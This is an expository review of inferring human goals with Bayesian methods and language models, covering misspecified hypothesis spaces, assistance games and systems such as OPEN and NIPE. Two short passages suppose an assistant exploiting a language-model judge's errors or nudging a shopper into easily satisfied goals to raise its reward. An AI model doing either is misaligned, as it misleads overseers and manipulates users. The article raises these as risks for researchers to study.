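# Pretrained language models as open-ended hypothesis spaces for inferring human goals

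## Goal inference and the problem of a missing goal

Goal inference is the problem of working out what a person wants from what they do and say. Any machine that helps people faces this problem, because people leave most of what they want unsaid. Someone who asks a household robot for a cup of coffee rarely adds that the robot should keep the cup upright and not carry it over the laptop. Economists study a version of the problem in the theory of revealed preference, and psychologists study how people infer one another's goals. In AI research it is usually called inverse reinforcement learning, because it looks for the reward that explains a given behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward.

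Most methods for inferring a person's goal choose among goals that their designers fixed in advance. When the person wants something else, the assistant can't infer it, and often infers a wrong goal with high confidence. Since 2023, researchers have tried to solve this problem by having language models write the possible goals as ordinary sentences. The failures this could fix depend on how the older methods work and where they fail.

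### From actions to beliefs

Call each thing the person might want a candidate goal, and the set of all goals the assistant can consider its hypothesis space. Before the person does anything, the assistant gives each goal g a probability P(g), the prior. Then the person takes an action a. For every goal the assistant asks how probable that action would be if the goal were the true one; this is the likelihood, P(a | g). Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the belief after the evidence:

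P(g | a) = P(a | g) P(g) / Σ P(a | g′) P(g′)

The sum in the denominator runs over every goal g′ in the hypothesis space and makes the posteriors add up to one. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) gives the same rule for statistics in general, with an unknown parameter in place of the goal. After each new action, the assistant applies the rule again, using the last posterior as the new prior. Because each update multiplies the prior, a goal that starts at zero, as any goal left out of the hypothesis space does, stays at zero whatever the person does.

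The likelihood is the hard part, because it amounts to a small theory of how people behave. The usual choice is the noisily rational model, or Boltzmann rationality, in which people tend to pick better options but sometimes don't:

P(a | g) = exp(β V(a, g)) / Σ exp(β V(a′, g))

Here V(a, g) is how good action a is for someone with goal g, the sum runs over the actions open to the person, and β (beta) sets how reliably she picks the better one. If she is choosing between two yoghurts and one is better by one unit of value, she picks at random when β = 0, takes the better one 73% of the time when β = 1, and takes it more than 99% of the time when β = 5. As β goes to infinity, this approaches 100%. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the most common model of noisy choice in machine learning and argues that researchers need better ones.

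V needs a form too. Robotics researchers mostly use a parametric reward, a fixed formula with adjustable numbers. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, write it in the standard way, as weights times features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Each feature φ measures one aspect of the situation s. For a robot arm carrying coffee, the features might be the distance to the laptop, the height above the table, the distance to the person and how upright the cup is. Each weight w is how much the person cares about that feature. Inferring what the person wants then becomes a search over k numbers, which computers handle well. But leaving a feature out has the same effect as permanently fixing its weight at zero.

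*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) combines these pieces into a single model that most researchers now call an assistance game. A person and an assistant act in the same world and receive the same reward. A random draw at the start fixes the reward's parameters. Both players know the distribution behind the draw, but only the person sees the result. Because they share the reward, the assistant has reason to watch and ask, and the person has reason to teach. The paper proves that both can play optimally using only the current state of the world and the assistant's belief about the parameters. Whatever the assistant gets right or wrong about the person is therefore contained in that belief, which covers only the parameters the designers allowed.

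A very large set of parameters can still leave out the person's goal. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) solved one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰, in which the assistant helps someone build a house in the video game Minecraft. Each of those goals is an arrangement of blocks in a grid, so none of them can represent a player's wish to put the roof on herself.

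### When the true goal is not on the list

Suppose a shopper avoids dairy, but her shopping assistant considers only two possible goals for her, "cheapest" and "fewest calories". She keeps choosing products such as oat milk and sorbet. Each choice has a probability of 0.4 under "cheapest" and 0.7 under "fewest calories", so it multiplies the odds in favour of calories by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. From equal priors, eight choices bring the odds to about 88 to 1. The assistant now assigns almost 99% probability to "fewest calories", and may well put skimmed milk in her basket even though she avoids dairy.

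Now add "no dairy" to the list, with a prior of only 0.01. The other two goals get 0.495 each. The new goal predicts her choices well, at 0.95 apiece, and the posteriors move like this:

| Choices seen | Cheapest | Fewest calories | No dairy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% |
| 8 | 1% | 80% | 19% |
| 16 | under 0.01% | 27% | 73% |
| 24 | under 0.01% | 3% | 97% |

"No dairy" overtakes calories at the thirteenth choice. With a prior of one in a million, it would have needed 43. So the assistant can still infer a goal with a low prior if the person makes enough choices. If the goal is missing from its hypotheses, the assistant can never infer it, and further choices only raise the probability it assigns to calories.

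The mathematician's version of this goes back to a theorem that Berk published in 1966. It needs a measure of how far a candidate's predictions lie from what really happens, and the right one turns out to be the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(g) = Σ f(x) ln( f(x) / f(x | g) )

In this formula f(x) is how often the person really does x, and f(x | g) is how often she would do it under candidate g. The divergence is zero when the two match and grows when the candidate gives low probability to things the person does often. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a textbook, derives the consequence for two candidates A and B. After t observations the posterior of A is roughly

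1 / (1 + k exp(−t [D(B) − D(A)]))

where k is the prior odds of B against A. If A is the closer of the two, the exponential shrinks towards zero and belief in A goes to one. Only the gap between the two divergences appears in the expression. Their size doesn't, so both candidates can be badly wrong and the better of them still ends up with all the belief. In the textbook's own example a signal takes the value a two times in three, while the agent considers only four in five and one in two. The divergences are close, about 0.049 and 0.057, and the agent still ends up certain of four in five.

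This result holds generally but not always. Sosa and colleagues state it for a finite list of candidates and independent observations from one unchanging source, assuming finite divergences, a single closest candidate and a positive prior on every candidate. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends it to far richer hypothesis spaces, but requires conditions on how complicated the space is and how much prior probability lies near the closest point. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the usual condition on the prior isn't enough. Real shopping also violates the independence assumption, because shelves change and people remember what they bought last week. The result is still a good guide to the kind of failure to expect.

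The "closest" goal is the one that best predicts the behaviour the assistant happened to see, but it can be a terrible guide to action elsewhere. In an aisle where the low-calorie products are mostly plant-based, the calorie goal predicts the dairy-avoiding shopper's choices rather well, but an assistant using that goal two aisles on would recommend low-fat yoghurt.

The posterior also gives no sign that the true goal is missing. The textbook has an example of an agent that becomes more and more certain of its favourite hypothesis while the data become less and less probable under its own model. The same happens in the shopping case. Someone who counted calories would make all eight of the observed choices only about 6% of the time, and all sixteen about 0.3% of the time. Such low probabilities should raise suspicion, but Bayes' rule divides by the total probability of the data across all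 the candidates, so the posterior shows only how the candidates compare with each other.

### Missing goals, bad priors and bad models of people

Researchers use "misspecification" to mean any mismatch between the assistant's model and reality. The term covers several faults that need different fixes, and an assistant can have all of them at once.

An observer cannot infer a goal that is missing from its hypothesis space, however much behavior it watches. Someone or something has to add the goal. With a parametric reward, a missing goal usually means that the reward lacks a feature. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations (2023)* describes how the robot may then recover the wrong reward, because the person gives feedback based on the features she cares about and the robot interprets it as if it were about its own features.

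A badly set prior is in principle a milder fault than a missing goal, because the true goal is on the list and enough evidence will correct its far too low starting probability. But that evidence may come too late. After three choices "no dairy" still stands at about 4%, and an assistant that has to fill the basket at that point will do no better than one that never had the goal. Merker and colleagues encountered the same problem with a robot that first watches demonstrations and then asks the person to choose between pairs of movements. People who demonstrate a task attend to some features and neglect others, so the robot starts its questions with a misleading belief and spends the early ones correcting it. When Merker and colleagues flattened the robot's belief about the neglected features before the first question, it beat the standard method by up to 30.8% in simulation, with the largest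 gains when it could ask only a few questions.

The last fault is a wrong model of human behaviour. The true goal may be on the list with a sensible prior and still lose, because the assistant misjudges what people with that goal do. For example, a shopper might want the cheapest item but choose by the yellow offer labels, in a shop where most of those labels are on low-calorie products. An assistant that assumes she compares prices will take her choices as evidence that she wants fewer calories, and further choices will reinforce the mistake. Berk's theorem applies again, because the posterior concentrates on the pairing of a goal and a theory of behaviour that best predicts her choices.

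People depart from the best choice in ways that aren't random noise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list framing effects, loss aversion, anchoring and the habit of taking the first option that is good enough. One could try to learn people's biases along with their goals, but behavior alone can't separate the two. In the formula for noisy choice, flipping the sign of β and of every value V leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a person who reliably pursues a goal behaves exactly like one who reliably works against the opposite goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simpler models of human decision-making doesn't rule out the second interpretation, so some assumption about people has to come from outside the data. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that an assistant which has learned from a poor model of people may do badly with real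 ones.

### Noticing that a goal is missing

Bayes' rule discards the warning that no listed goal fits, but an assistant may be able to recover it from β. Engineers normally fix β in advance. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot infer β along with the goal, so that it holds a joint belief over pairs of goal and β. When a goal on the list explains what the person does, the robot infers a high β for that goal, because she looks like someone pursuing it competently. When her real goal is missing, her behavior looks close to random under every candidate, so the inferred β is low for all of them. If the most probable β is below a chosen threshold for every goal, the robot can stop and ask, or ignore the input and carry on as before.

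Doubling all the weights and halving β gives the same predictions, so the value of β is meaningful only if the weights have a fixed scale. Bobu and colleagues therefore consider only weight vectors of length one.

In a test of the method, 12 people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf down to a table, past a laptop. The robot's reward had three features: efficiency of movement, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. When the participants tried to protect the laptop, the robot inferred the right goal with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot's features did not cover, its belief spread almost evenly over all the goals at the lowest values of β. Pooling all 12 demonstrations strengthened this result.

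Two further set-ups went less well. In one, participants again protected their own bodies but started from a different position, and some of their movements happened to avoid the laptop too. From those movements the robot inferred, with a high β, that they were protecting the laptop. A feature that correlates with the missing one can therefore hide the gap. In the other set-up, participants tried to keep the cup close to the table, a goal the robot did have. The mathematically best path drops the cup to table height at once and keeps it there, but most people lowered it gradually. As a result, a single demonstration no longer pointed clearly to the right goal, though all 12 together did. The error was in the model of behaviour rather than the list of goals, but people still looked noisy. A low β is evidence that something in the model is wrong, but it doesn't show whether the error is in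 the goals or in the theory of how people pursue them.

Bobu and colleagues also built a faster version for physical corrections, where the person pushes the arm while it moves. The robot compares the push with the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. If the robot knows about the cup's height but not its orientation, a downward push to lower the cup matches this gentlest push, while a twist to set the cup upright does not. The robot then scales its learning by the probability that its features explain the push. In a study with 12 participants and four tasks, this version came significantly closer to the desired movement than a robot with fixed β when the correction concerned an unknown feature, and did no worse when the feature was known. Participants also reported less unintended learning. They did not rate the robot as significantly better at understanding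 what they wanted, roughly as expected, since the method keeps the robot from learning something false but does not help it represent the true goal.

Bobu and colleagues warn that a missing goal becomes harder to detect as the hypothesis space becomes more expressive, because a rich enough space will contain some goal that fits almost any single action. Their experiments used three features. A space of English sentences will nearly always contain a wrong goal that happens to fit, so a low β should flag a missing goal less often in the spaces designed to be most complete. This makes it more important to include the right goal from the start.

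*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows why a designer struggles to list every goal in advance. In its example, a shopper starts with "buy cake ingredients", narrows it to a vanilla cake for twelve, and mentions that it must contain no dairy only after the assistant asks a question. A standard assistance game needs the full set of such goals before the conversation begins, whereas Ma and colleagues have a language model propose them during it. A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned to predict how a passage continues from an enormous body of text. Because people in that text talk about allergies, religious diets and fussy guests as well as prices and calories, the model may propose "no dairy" even if no designer thought of it, but only experiments can show how often it proposes the right goal.

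## Writing human goals as sentences

A parametric reward can represent "no dairy" only if one of its features measures dairy. An assistant whose candidate goals are sentences can consider "no dairy", "a cake my grandmother would recognise" or "nothing that needs an oven" even if no designer thought of these goals or defined features for them. Bayes' rule still applies, since it requires only a prior and a likelihood for each candidate.

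Weights are more convenient than sentences in some ways, though. A program can compute a reward directly from a weight vector, and it can search the space in small steps because a small change to a weight makes a small change to the reward. But sentences with similar wording can express different goals. For example, "no dairy" and "no dairy except butter" call for different shopping baskets. "Avoid all milk products" shares no words with "no dairy" but calls for the same basket.

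### Goals that change during the conversation

Ma and colleagues arrive at their framework, the open-universe assistance game, by loosening older models one assumption at a time. Their cake-shopping assistant first knows what the shopper wants but not what the shop has in stock, and its designers must list every product that might be on the shelves. An "open-universe" model from 2013 removes that list, so the assistant can discover products that nobody told it about. An assistance game then makes the shopper's goal unknown too. Each goal g corresponds to a set S_g of shopping carts that satisfy it, and the reward for a cart s is

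r(s, g) = 1 if s is in S_g, and 0 otherwise

The goal is still a single item from a list the designers wrote in advance. Ma and colleagues therefore treat goals the way the 2013 model treats products. They replace the single goal g with a set {g₁, g₂, …} whose size and contents can change between turns, and they define the reward as the number of active goals that the cart satisfies.

In the cake example, the set of goals grows as the shopper adds "vanilla cake for 12", then "no dairy", and perhaps later names certain brands or says what she has at home. Once the right items are in the cart, the assistant removes the goals they satisfy. This works for "buy flour" but not for "no dairy", because the assistant could still add butter later.

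Counting goals also ignores how much each one matters. Suppose the shopper wants a vanilla cake, no dairy, a certain brand of flour and a certain brand of sugar. A cart for a vanilla cake with both brands and some butter satisfies three goals, while a dairy-free one with the wrong brands satisfies two, so the count favours the cart with butter. Ma and colleagues say that the framework could also include constraints and other kinds of specification, which it would need in order to handle an allergy.

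They justify letting the goals change by citing psychologist Paul Slovic's 1995 work on how people construct preferences when asked about them, and philosopher Michael Bratman's view of intentions as partial plans that people fill in as they go. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue for a similar view. In their model of a decision, a person evaluates the options under separate concepts, such as health or beauty, then weighs these evaluations against each other where she can, and only then chooses. On this view, a shopper may have no preference about frosting until someone asks, so the assistant has no preference to infer before then.

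A shopper with a dairy allergy already wants "no dairy" before the conversation starts, so the assistant discovers this preference rather than helping to construct it, and only the assistant's belief changes. A standard assistance game can handle this if "no dairy" is on its list of possible preferences. The experiments by Ma and colleagues also mostly test this kind of discovery. Their simulated shoppers are language models with fixed profiles, written before the conversation, and an instruction not to reveal their preferences too quickly. One profile describes Emily, a freelance writer with a dairy allergy whose favourite is vegan carrot cake with cashew frosting.

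If people construct preferences as they go, the assistant's questions help to shape them. An assistant that maximised the number of satisfied goals could then earn a high reward by leading the shopper to adopt many easily satisfied goals. This problem follows from how the reward is defined, and Ma and colleagues did not observe it. Their algorithm, GOOD, has language models propose and rank goals and doesn't explicitly maximise this reward.

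### A vast space that designers fixed

Other recent assistance games still represent the person's goal as a parameter instead of a sentence. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses a single goal parameter drawn from a distribution that both players know, so the person can work out what the robot believes after each action. A person can't work out in advance which sentences a language model will propose as goals, but she can at least read them.

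AssistanceZero shows that an assistant can work with a very large fixed space of goals. Its Minecraft world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. No assistant could list the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so Laidlaw and colleagues use a neural network to predict the probability of each block type at each position. A program computes the reward from a simple count of the blocks the players must place or break to reach the goal. An action earns a point if it reduces the count and loses a point if it increases it.

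Because this reward is exact and takes little compute, the assistant can practise on a huge number of simulated games. When it played with a simulated person, it built about 26% of the house and cut the person's building actions from 245 to 179. Sixteen human participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

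Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a way to do the same for chatbots, using a large dataset of task descriptions in ordinary language as the goals. One language model would play the user, and another would decide whether the conversation had completed the task. For programming assistants, they suggest using sets of tests as goals. This would keep the reward exact, since code either passes a test or fails it, but it only works for goals that someone can write as tests.

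A system can also start with a short list of goals and add to it during the task. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The robot keeps a short list of goals such as "open the oven", updates its belief in each as the person steers, and regularly uses a language model to generate a new list. Once the oven is open, the new list can include "put food in the oven". A system with fixed goals is the special case that generates its list only once, at the start.

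The sentences don't specify how the robot should move, so the language model also writes a small program for each goal. The robot compares the joystick input with the motion each program would produce. If the input matches none of them, the person gets full control back. In a study, 12 participants spent less time steering than with existing methods, but they still had to correct the robot's fine movements because the programs were imperfect.

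### Translating a situation into a formal model

A language model can also translate the rest of the situation into code and leave the inference to a conventional program. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, tested this on written descriptions of a game show. A player, Alice, is trying to reach one of three trophies, some of them behind locked doors, and the reader has to guess which. GPT-3.5 translates the sentences about the course, its rules and Alice's actions into a standard planning language. The system builds a map that fits the description, and a planner finds the most efficient route to each trophy. The noisily rational model then gives the likelihood of Alice's moves, using values calculated from the planner's routes.

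In one puzzle, the gold trophy is two steps east of Alice, the silver three steps south and the bronze five steps south. NIPE's prior probability for each trophy is inversely proportional to the effort of reaching it. If effort is simply the number of steps, gold starts at about 48%, silver at 32% and bronze at 19%. Alice then walks four steps south, past the silver trophy. An efficient player who wanted silver would have stopped there, so NIPE strongly favours bronze, as did the human participants. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured silver when asked directly.

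Across 18 such puzzles, NIPE's answers had a correlation of 0.93 with people's average judgments, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4 and 0.10 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 did worst on puzzles with an unusual rule under which a key opens only doors of a different colour. On those puzzles, its correlation with people's judgments was close to zero.

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to pictures. Its system, LIRAS, uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google model, to write the rules of the environment, list the goals, beliefs and costs the person in the pictures might have, and read each image one grid square at a time. A Bayesian program then infers the person's state of mind. For comparison, the team gave Gemini the same formal model and had it answer without the Bayesian program. They also asked OpenAI's o3, a much stronger reasoning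 model, to answer directly. The table gives each system's correlation with human judgments.

| What people judged | LIRAS | Same model, no Bayesian program | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student choosing a food truck: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Student choosing a food truck: desires | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Astronaut crossing terrain: rewards | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Astronaut crossing terrain: costs | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 |
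| Maze, each key opens one door of its colour | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Maze, two keys needed per door | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Maze, reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Maze, keys open other colours | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.79 |
| Maze, two players | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

The middle column is the most informative because its answers came from the same language model with the same kind of formal description, but without the explicit inference. Those answers were often close to useless. The advantage over o3 is less certain, because o3 did better in three of the nine rows and more capable models have appeared since.

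Neither NIPE nor LIRAS solves the problem of a missing goal. The game-show text names three trophies, so NIPE's list has three goals. If Alice is trying to lose, or just wants to look around, NIPE will still divide the probability among the trophies. A new description can add goals, but the list is still fixed within one situation. LIRAS also needs someone to specify the possible actions and the grid size. It keeps generating code until the program runs, but code that runs may still describe the situation incorrectly.

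The formal model makes it easy to check whether someone has achieved a goal. For example, a program can look up whether Alice holds the bronze trophy.

### Deciding whether a sentence is satisfied

A sentence doesn't come with such a check. "Vanilla cake for 12" should pick out a set of shopping carts, but something has to look at each cart and decide whether it holds enough flour. In most of these methods that is another call to a language model. The reward is then really

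r(s, g) = J(s, g)

where J is the judge's verdict on outcome s. The same sentence can therefore give different rewards under different judges.

One of Ma and colleagues' simulated shoppers wants a cosy, nostalgic dinner that feels like it came from a mid-century kitchen. An assistant could be certain of that sentence and still buy the wrong food, because the language model that judges foods against it applies "nostalgic" differently than the shopper would. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call concepts like nostalgia thick evaluative concepts, which combine description with approval. They think language models may have learned roughly what many of these concepts mean, but doubt that the models reason well about complicated combinations of them. A designer can see when a parametric reward has no feature for nostalgia, but the judge's error is hidden because the sentence itself looks right.

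Ma and colleagues compared a language-model judge with human raters who used the same instructions. The model's and the raters' scores for the assistants' actions and carts correlated at 0.99 on part of the shopping task and 0.85 on part of a household-robot task. These correlations mainly show that the model and the raters ranked the competing methods similarly. They are weaker evidence that the two would agree on whether a particular cart suits a particular shopper.

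A judge can also slow the assistant down. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a cooking robot that uses a language model as a judge while it plans. The model scores how relevant each possible action is to each candidate goal and each of the person's stated preferences. If the goal is a fruit parfait, cutting fruit should score higher than frying bacon. The robot adds up these scores and looks for the best sequence of actions. With five goals, two preferences and ten possible actions, it needs 70 scores to choose a single step. In three real-world trials, the robot took 12 to 14 seconds per step, even with a small model and a plan only two steps deep.

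Ghose and colleagues say that the judge makes their method more variable and harder to understand. In one of their simulations, the robot had all 30 possible recipes but still relied on language models, and it added an average of 1.92 unnecessary steps per recipe. The team then replaced the judge with counts of how often each action appeared in a bank of known solutions, and replaced the language model's predictions of the goal with a trained classifier. The average fell to 0.12. Because both parts changed at once, the judge may account for only some of the difference.

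Laidlaw and colleagues hope that giving a judge the task description will discourage deception, since an assistant that fools the simulated person would still get a low reward. That is plausible if the judge can check the result independently. Otherwise, an assistant trained to get high rewards will learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Paraphrases and nested goals

Suppose a shopping assistant assigns 20% probability to each of five candidate goals: "no dairy", "avoid milk products", "dairy-free only", "fewest calories" and "cheapest". The first three mean the same thing, so avoiding dairy gets 60% only because it is worded three ways. If the assistant merged those three and gave each meaning an equal share, avoiding dairy would get 33%.

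More evidence doesn't remove this bias. The three paraphrases predict the same choices, so Bayes' rule multiplies them all by the same likelihood, and the extra factor of three stays in the odds. If the assistant had instead started with three versions of "fewest calories", the dairy-avoiding shopper from the earlier example would have had to make about four more choices to offset this bias.

The assistant makes the opposite error if it acts only on its most probable sentence. Suppose each of the three dairy sentences has 20% probability and "fewest calories" has 40%. The assistant will minimize calories, even though it gives avoiding dairy a total probability of 60%. Paraphrases also distort a reward based on the number of satisfied goals, because a dairy-free cart earns three points for one wish.

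Deleting duplicate goals can discard information. If an assistant samples 100 goals independently from a language model and 60 are about avoiding dairy, that suggests the model assigns dairy avoidance a high probability. The assistant should merge those sentences and add up their weights. If it instead asked for a list of different possibilities and got three versions of the same one, the repetition means little, and the merged goal should get the weight of only one sentence. The goal-proposal prompt of Ma and colleagues asks for "a couple of different lists", so its output is closer to the second case.

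An assistant has to recognise paraphrases before it can merge them. The usual test comes from research on whether language models know when their answers are unreliable. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) puts two answers in the same group if a small classifier finds that each implies the other in context. On 300 answers that people had labelled, the classifier was right 92.7% of the time for one set of questions and 95.5% for another. The results were less favourable in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), where groupings of this kind scored between about 0.6 and 0.9 on several measures of agreement with a human rater, with 1 being perfect agreement.

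The test separates two answers even when one only adds correct information to the other. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) criticises this strictness and proposes a graded measure of similarity instead. For goals, the strictness is often an advantage. "Vanilla cake" and "vanilla cake without dairy" are similar sentences, but an assistant that treated them as the same goal could harm someone.

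Merging can also group sentences with different meanings through a chain of links. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) links any two sentences that pass the test and treats all sentences connected by these links, even indirectly, as having the same meaning. If a classifier links "no dairy" to "no milk products" and "no milk products" to "no milk", a shopper who can't eat cheese ends up in the same group as one who just dislikes milk.

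Ma and colleagues prompt a language model to remove candidate goals that are "extremely repetitive" but not to combine any. They also always keep a candidate called "Baseline", which stands for some other goal not yet described. The language model can choose it when no other candidate fits. This lets the assistant represent that the true goal may be missing from the list, though not what that goal is.

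Nested goals are harder to handle than duplicates or rivals. For some shoppers, "healthy food" includes "no dairy". The assistant applies Bayes' rule as if exactly one candidate were true, so probability it gives to one of these sentences can't also go to the other, even if the shopper wants both. Suppose "healthy food" has 50%, "no dairy" 30% and "cheapest" 20%. If half the people who ask for healthy food also avoid dairy, and none of those who want the cheapest do, the chance that this shopper avoids dairy is 55%, but an assistant that uses only the probability of "no dairy" will estimate it at 30%.

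One way round this is to make each candidate a full profile, so that several wishes can be true together. Ma and colleagues do this with lists of up to eight goals, some vague and some specific. To find the probability of "no dairy", the assistant would have to add up the probabilities of all the lists that include it, in whatever wording. The number of possible lists also grows quickly, since ten wishes that may each be present or absent make 1,024 combinations.

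The alternative is to split the profile and keep a separate probability for each wish, which takes ten numbers instead of 1,024. This works well for mostly unrelated wishes, such as an allergy and a budget, but badly for alternatives. If a shopper wants either a chocolate cake or a lemon one, and the assistant gives each an independent 50%, it will assign a 25% chance to her wanting both and a 25% chance to her wanting neither.

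## Letting the model name the features and fitting the weights

Some of the more cautious language-model methods also use a parametric reward, with one weight for each feature that might matter to a person. The language model only names the features, and ordinary Bayesian statistics then estimates how much each one matters. Nobody has to write the feature list by hand, and the language model never has to estimate how probable a goal is.

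### How OPEN learns what someone likes to read

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) presents OPEN, a system of this kind. It learns which news articles a reader likes by asking her to choose between pairs of them.

OPEN first prompts GPT-4 for ten topics that may affect which articles people choose, ordered from most to least likely to interest them. In the study, the topics included politics, technology, health, sport, food, and education and careers. GPT-4 receives no information about the individual reader at this stage. OPEN then represents the reader's preferences as ten weights, one for each topic, positive for topics she likes and negative for topics she avoids.

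GPT-4's ranking sets the prior. Each weight starts with a bell curve centred on zero, since there is no evidence yet about whether this reader likes or dislikes the topic. The curve is wider for topics higher up the list:

spread of topic i ∝ 1.2 − 0.12i

A wide curve allows for strong likes and dislikes, while a narrow one implies that the topic hardly matters to anyone. The paper doesn't say whether i starts at 0 or 1, which matters for the tenth topic. If i starts at 0, the spreads run from 1.2 down to 0.12, so the tenth topic can still matter. If it starts at 1, as in the paper's formula for the possible questions, the tenth topic has a spread of zero. Its weight then stays at zero whatever the reader answers, just like a goal with a prior of zero. Education and careers comes last in the list that participants saw. If GPT-4 used the same order, OPEN may have been unable to learn that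 someone reads the news for career advice.

Next, OPEN chooses a pair of options for the reader to compare. Each option combines two of the ten topics, so there are 45 possible options and 990 pairs. The program scores each pair by expected information gain, which is how much an answer should reduce uncertainty about the weights on average, and picks the pair with the highest score. GPT-4 then invents a headline and a one-sentence summary for each option, so the reader compares two plausible articles instead of two lists of topics.

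To learn from the answer, OPEN needs a likelihood. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)]))

R(A) is the sum of option A's features, weighted by w. This is the noisily rational model with two options and β = 1. The probability of her choice depends only on the gap between R(A) and R(B), so an answer shows which article she prefers but not whether she would have read either.

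OPEN can't compute the exact posterior over ten continuous weights, so it approximates it with a set of particles. Each particle is a full set of ten weights, in effect one imaginary reader. Suppose one imaginary reader gives science a weight of 1.5 and politics 0.5, a second has those two weights swapped, and neither cares about travel or food. OPEN asks the real reader to choose between an article on science and travel and one on politics and food. The first imaginary reader would pick the science article 73% of the time, and the second 27% of the time. If the real reader picks science, the first particle ends up with 2.7 times the probability of the second.

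After each answer, the program fits a bell curve to the reweighted particles and draws a fresh set from it. This stops a few particles from taking all the weight, but a bell curve has only one peak. If the answers fit two different kinds of reader, many of the new particles will fall between them and resemble neither.

OPEN can then predict choices between real articles. GPT-4 assigns each article a value on every topic based on its headline and summary, and OPEN applies the fitted weights to these values.

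### What explicit weights added

Handa and colleagues tested OPEN with paid participants in the United States, between 39 and 48 in each condition. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then chose between articles in 15 pairs, drawn from 30 *New York Times* articles on subjects from recipes to the fighting in Myanmar. The main measure was the improvement in accuracy on those pairs, compared with accuracy before the first answer, summed over time. A method that learns early therefore scores higher than one that reaches the same accuracy late. The paper plots these scores but does not report the numbers.

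Handa and colleagues found that using explicit weights worked better than prompting. When GPT-4 read the answers to OPEN's questions and predicted the participants' choices itself, its accuracy improved less than OPEN's did. OPEN also chose better questions. When GPT-4 wrote its own pairwise questions about the same ten topics, accuracy rose less than with OPEN's questions, even though OPEN's weights were still used to make the predictions.

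Part of the first gap could come from the measure, which counts only improvement. Because OPEN's weights are centred on zero, its first predictions are close to chance. GPT-4 may start with better predictions of which headlines most people prefer, which would leave it less room to improve. The test also covered one subject and one model from 2023, and newer models may be better at in-context updating.

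However, GPT-4 made much better predictions from answers to open-ended questions than from choices between two options, whether OPEN or GPT-4 had chosen the pairs. This makes sense because a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, while a sentence can mention several topics, including some that aren't on the list. OPEN with its own questions and predictions still had the highest score, but it can't process free-form answers, so the study couldn't test its predictions with open-ended questions.

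One participant complained that the chatbot asking free-form questions seemed to have "its own 'agenda'", and another that it kept asking the same thing. Participants felt that GPT-4's pairwise questions had covered their preferences well, but much less so once they had seen the test articles.

The wording of the questions mattered too. In another condition, participants saw OPEN's questions as vectors and had to work out which topics the numbers stood for. The predictions were significantly worse, and one participant reported being "thoroughly confused".

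The team also asked participants to rank the ten topics and used those rankings to predict their choices, but the fitted weights predicted them better. Someone may know that she likes science more than sport without knowing how much more, and predictions about articles that mix topics depend on the size of that difference.

### Letting people edit the weights

Explicit weights can also be shown to the person they describe. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) turned a fitted preference model into sentences that people could correct.

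Wojtowicz and colleagues started from the kind of model that AI companies use to learn from human ratings. A language model converts each option into an embedding, here a list of 4,096 numbers representing the text, and a Bradley–Terry model fits a weight to each number. Twenty choices are too few to determine 4,096 weights. They give the example of a student who chose Brown University over Penn State. A person would guess that she wanted small classes, but the choice is equally consistent with a preference for names that come early in the alphabet.

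To rule out explanations like that, they had a language model list reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condense the reasons into named dimensions. These included privacy for moral dilemmas, running from "public" to "private", and emotional depth for films. The language model then judged which of two options scored higher on each dimension, and a Bradley–Terry model converted those judgments into a score for every option. A regression found the direction in the 4,096-number space that best matched each set of scores. They then represented a person's preferences with ten weights, one for each named direction.

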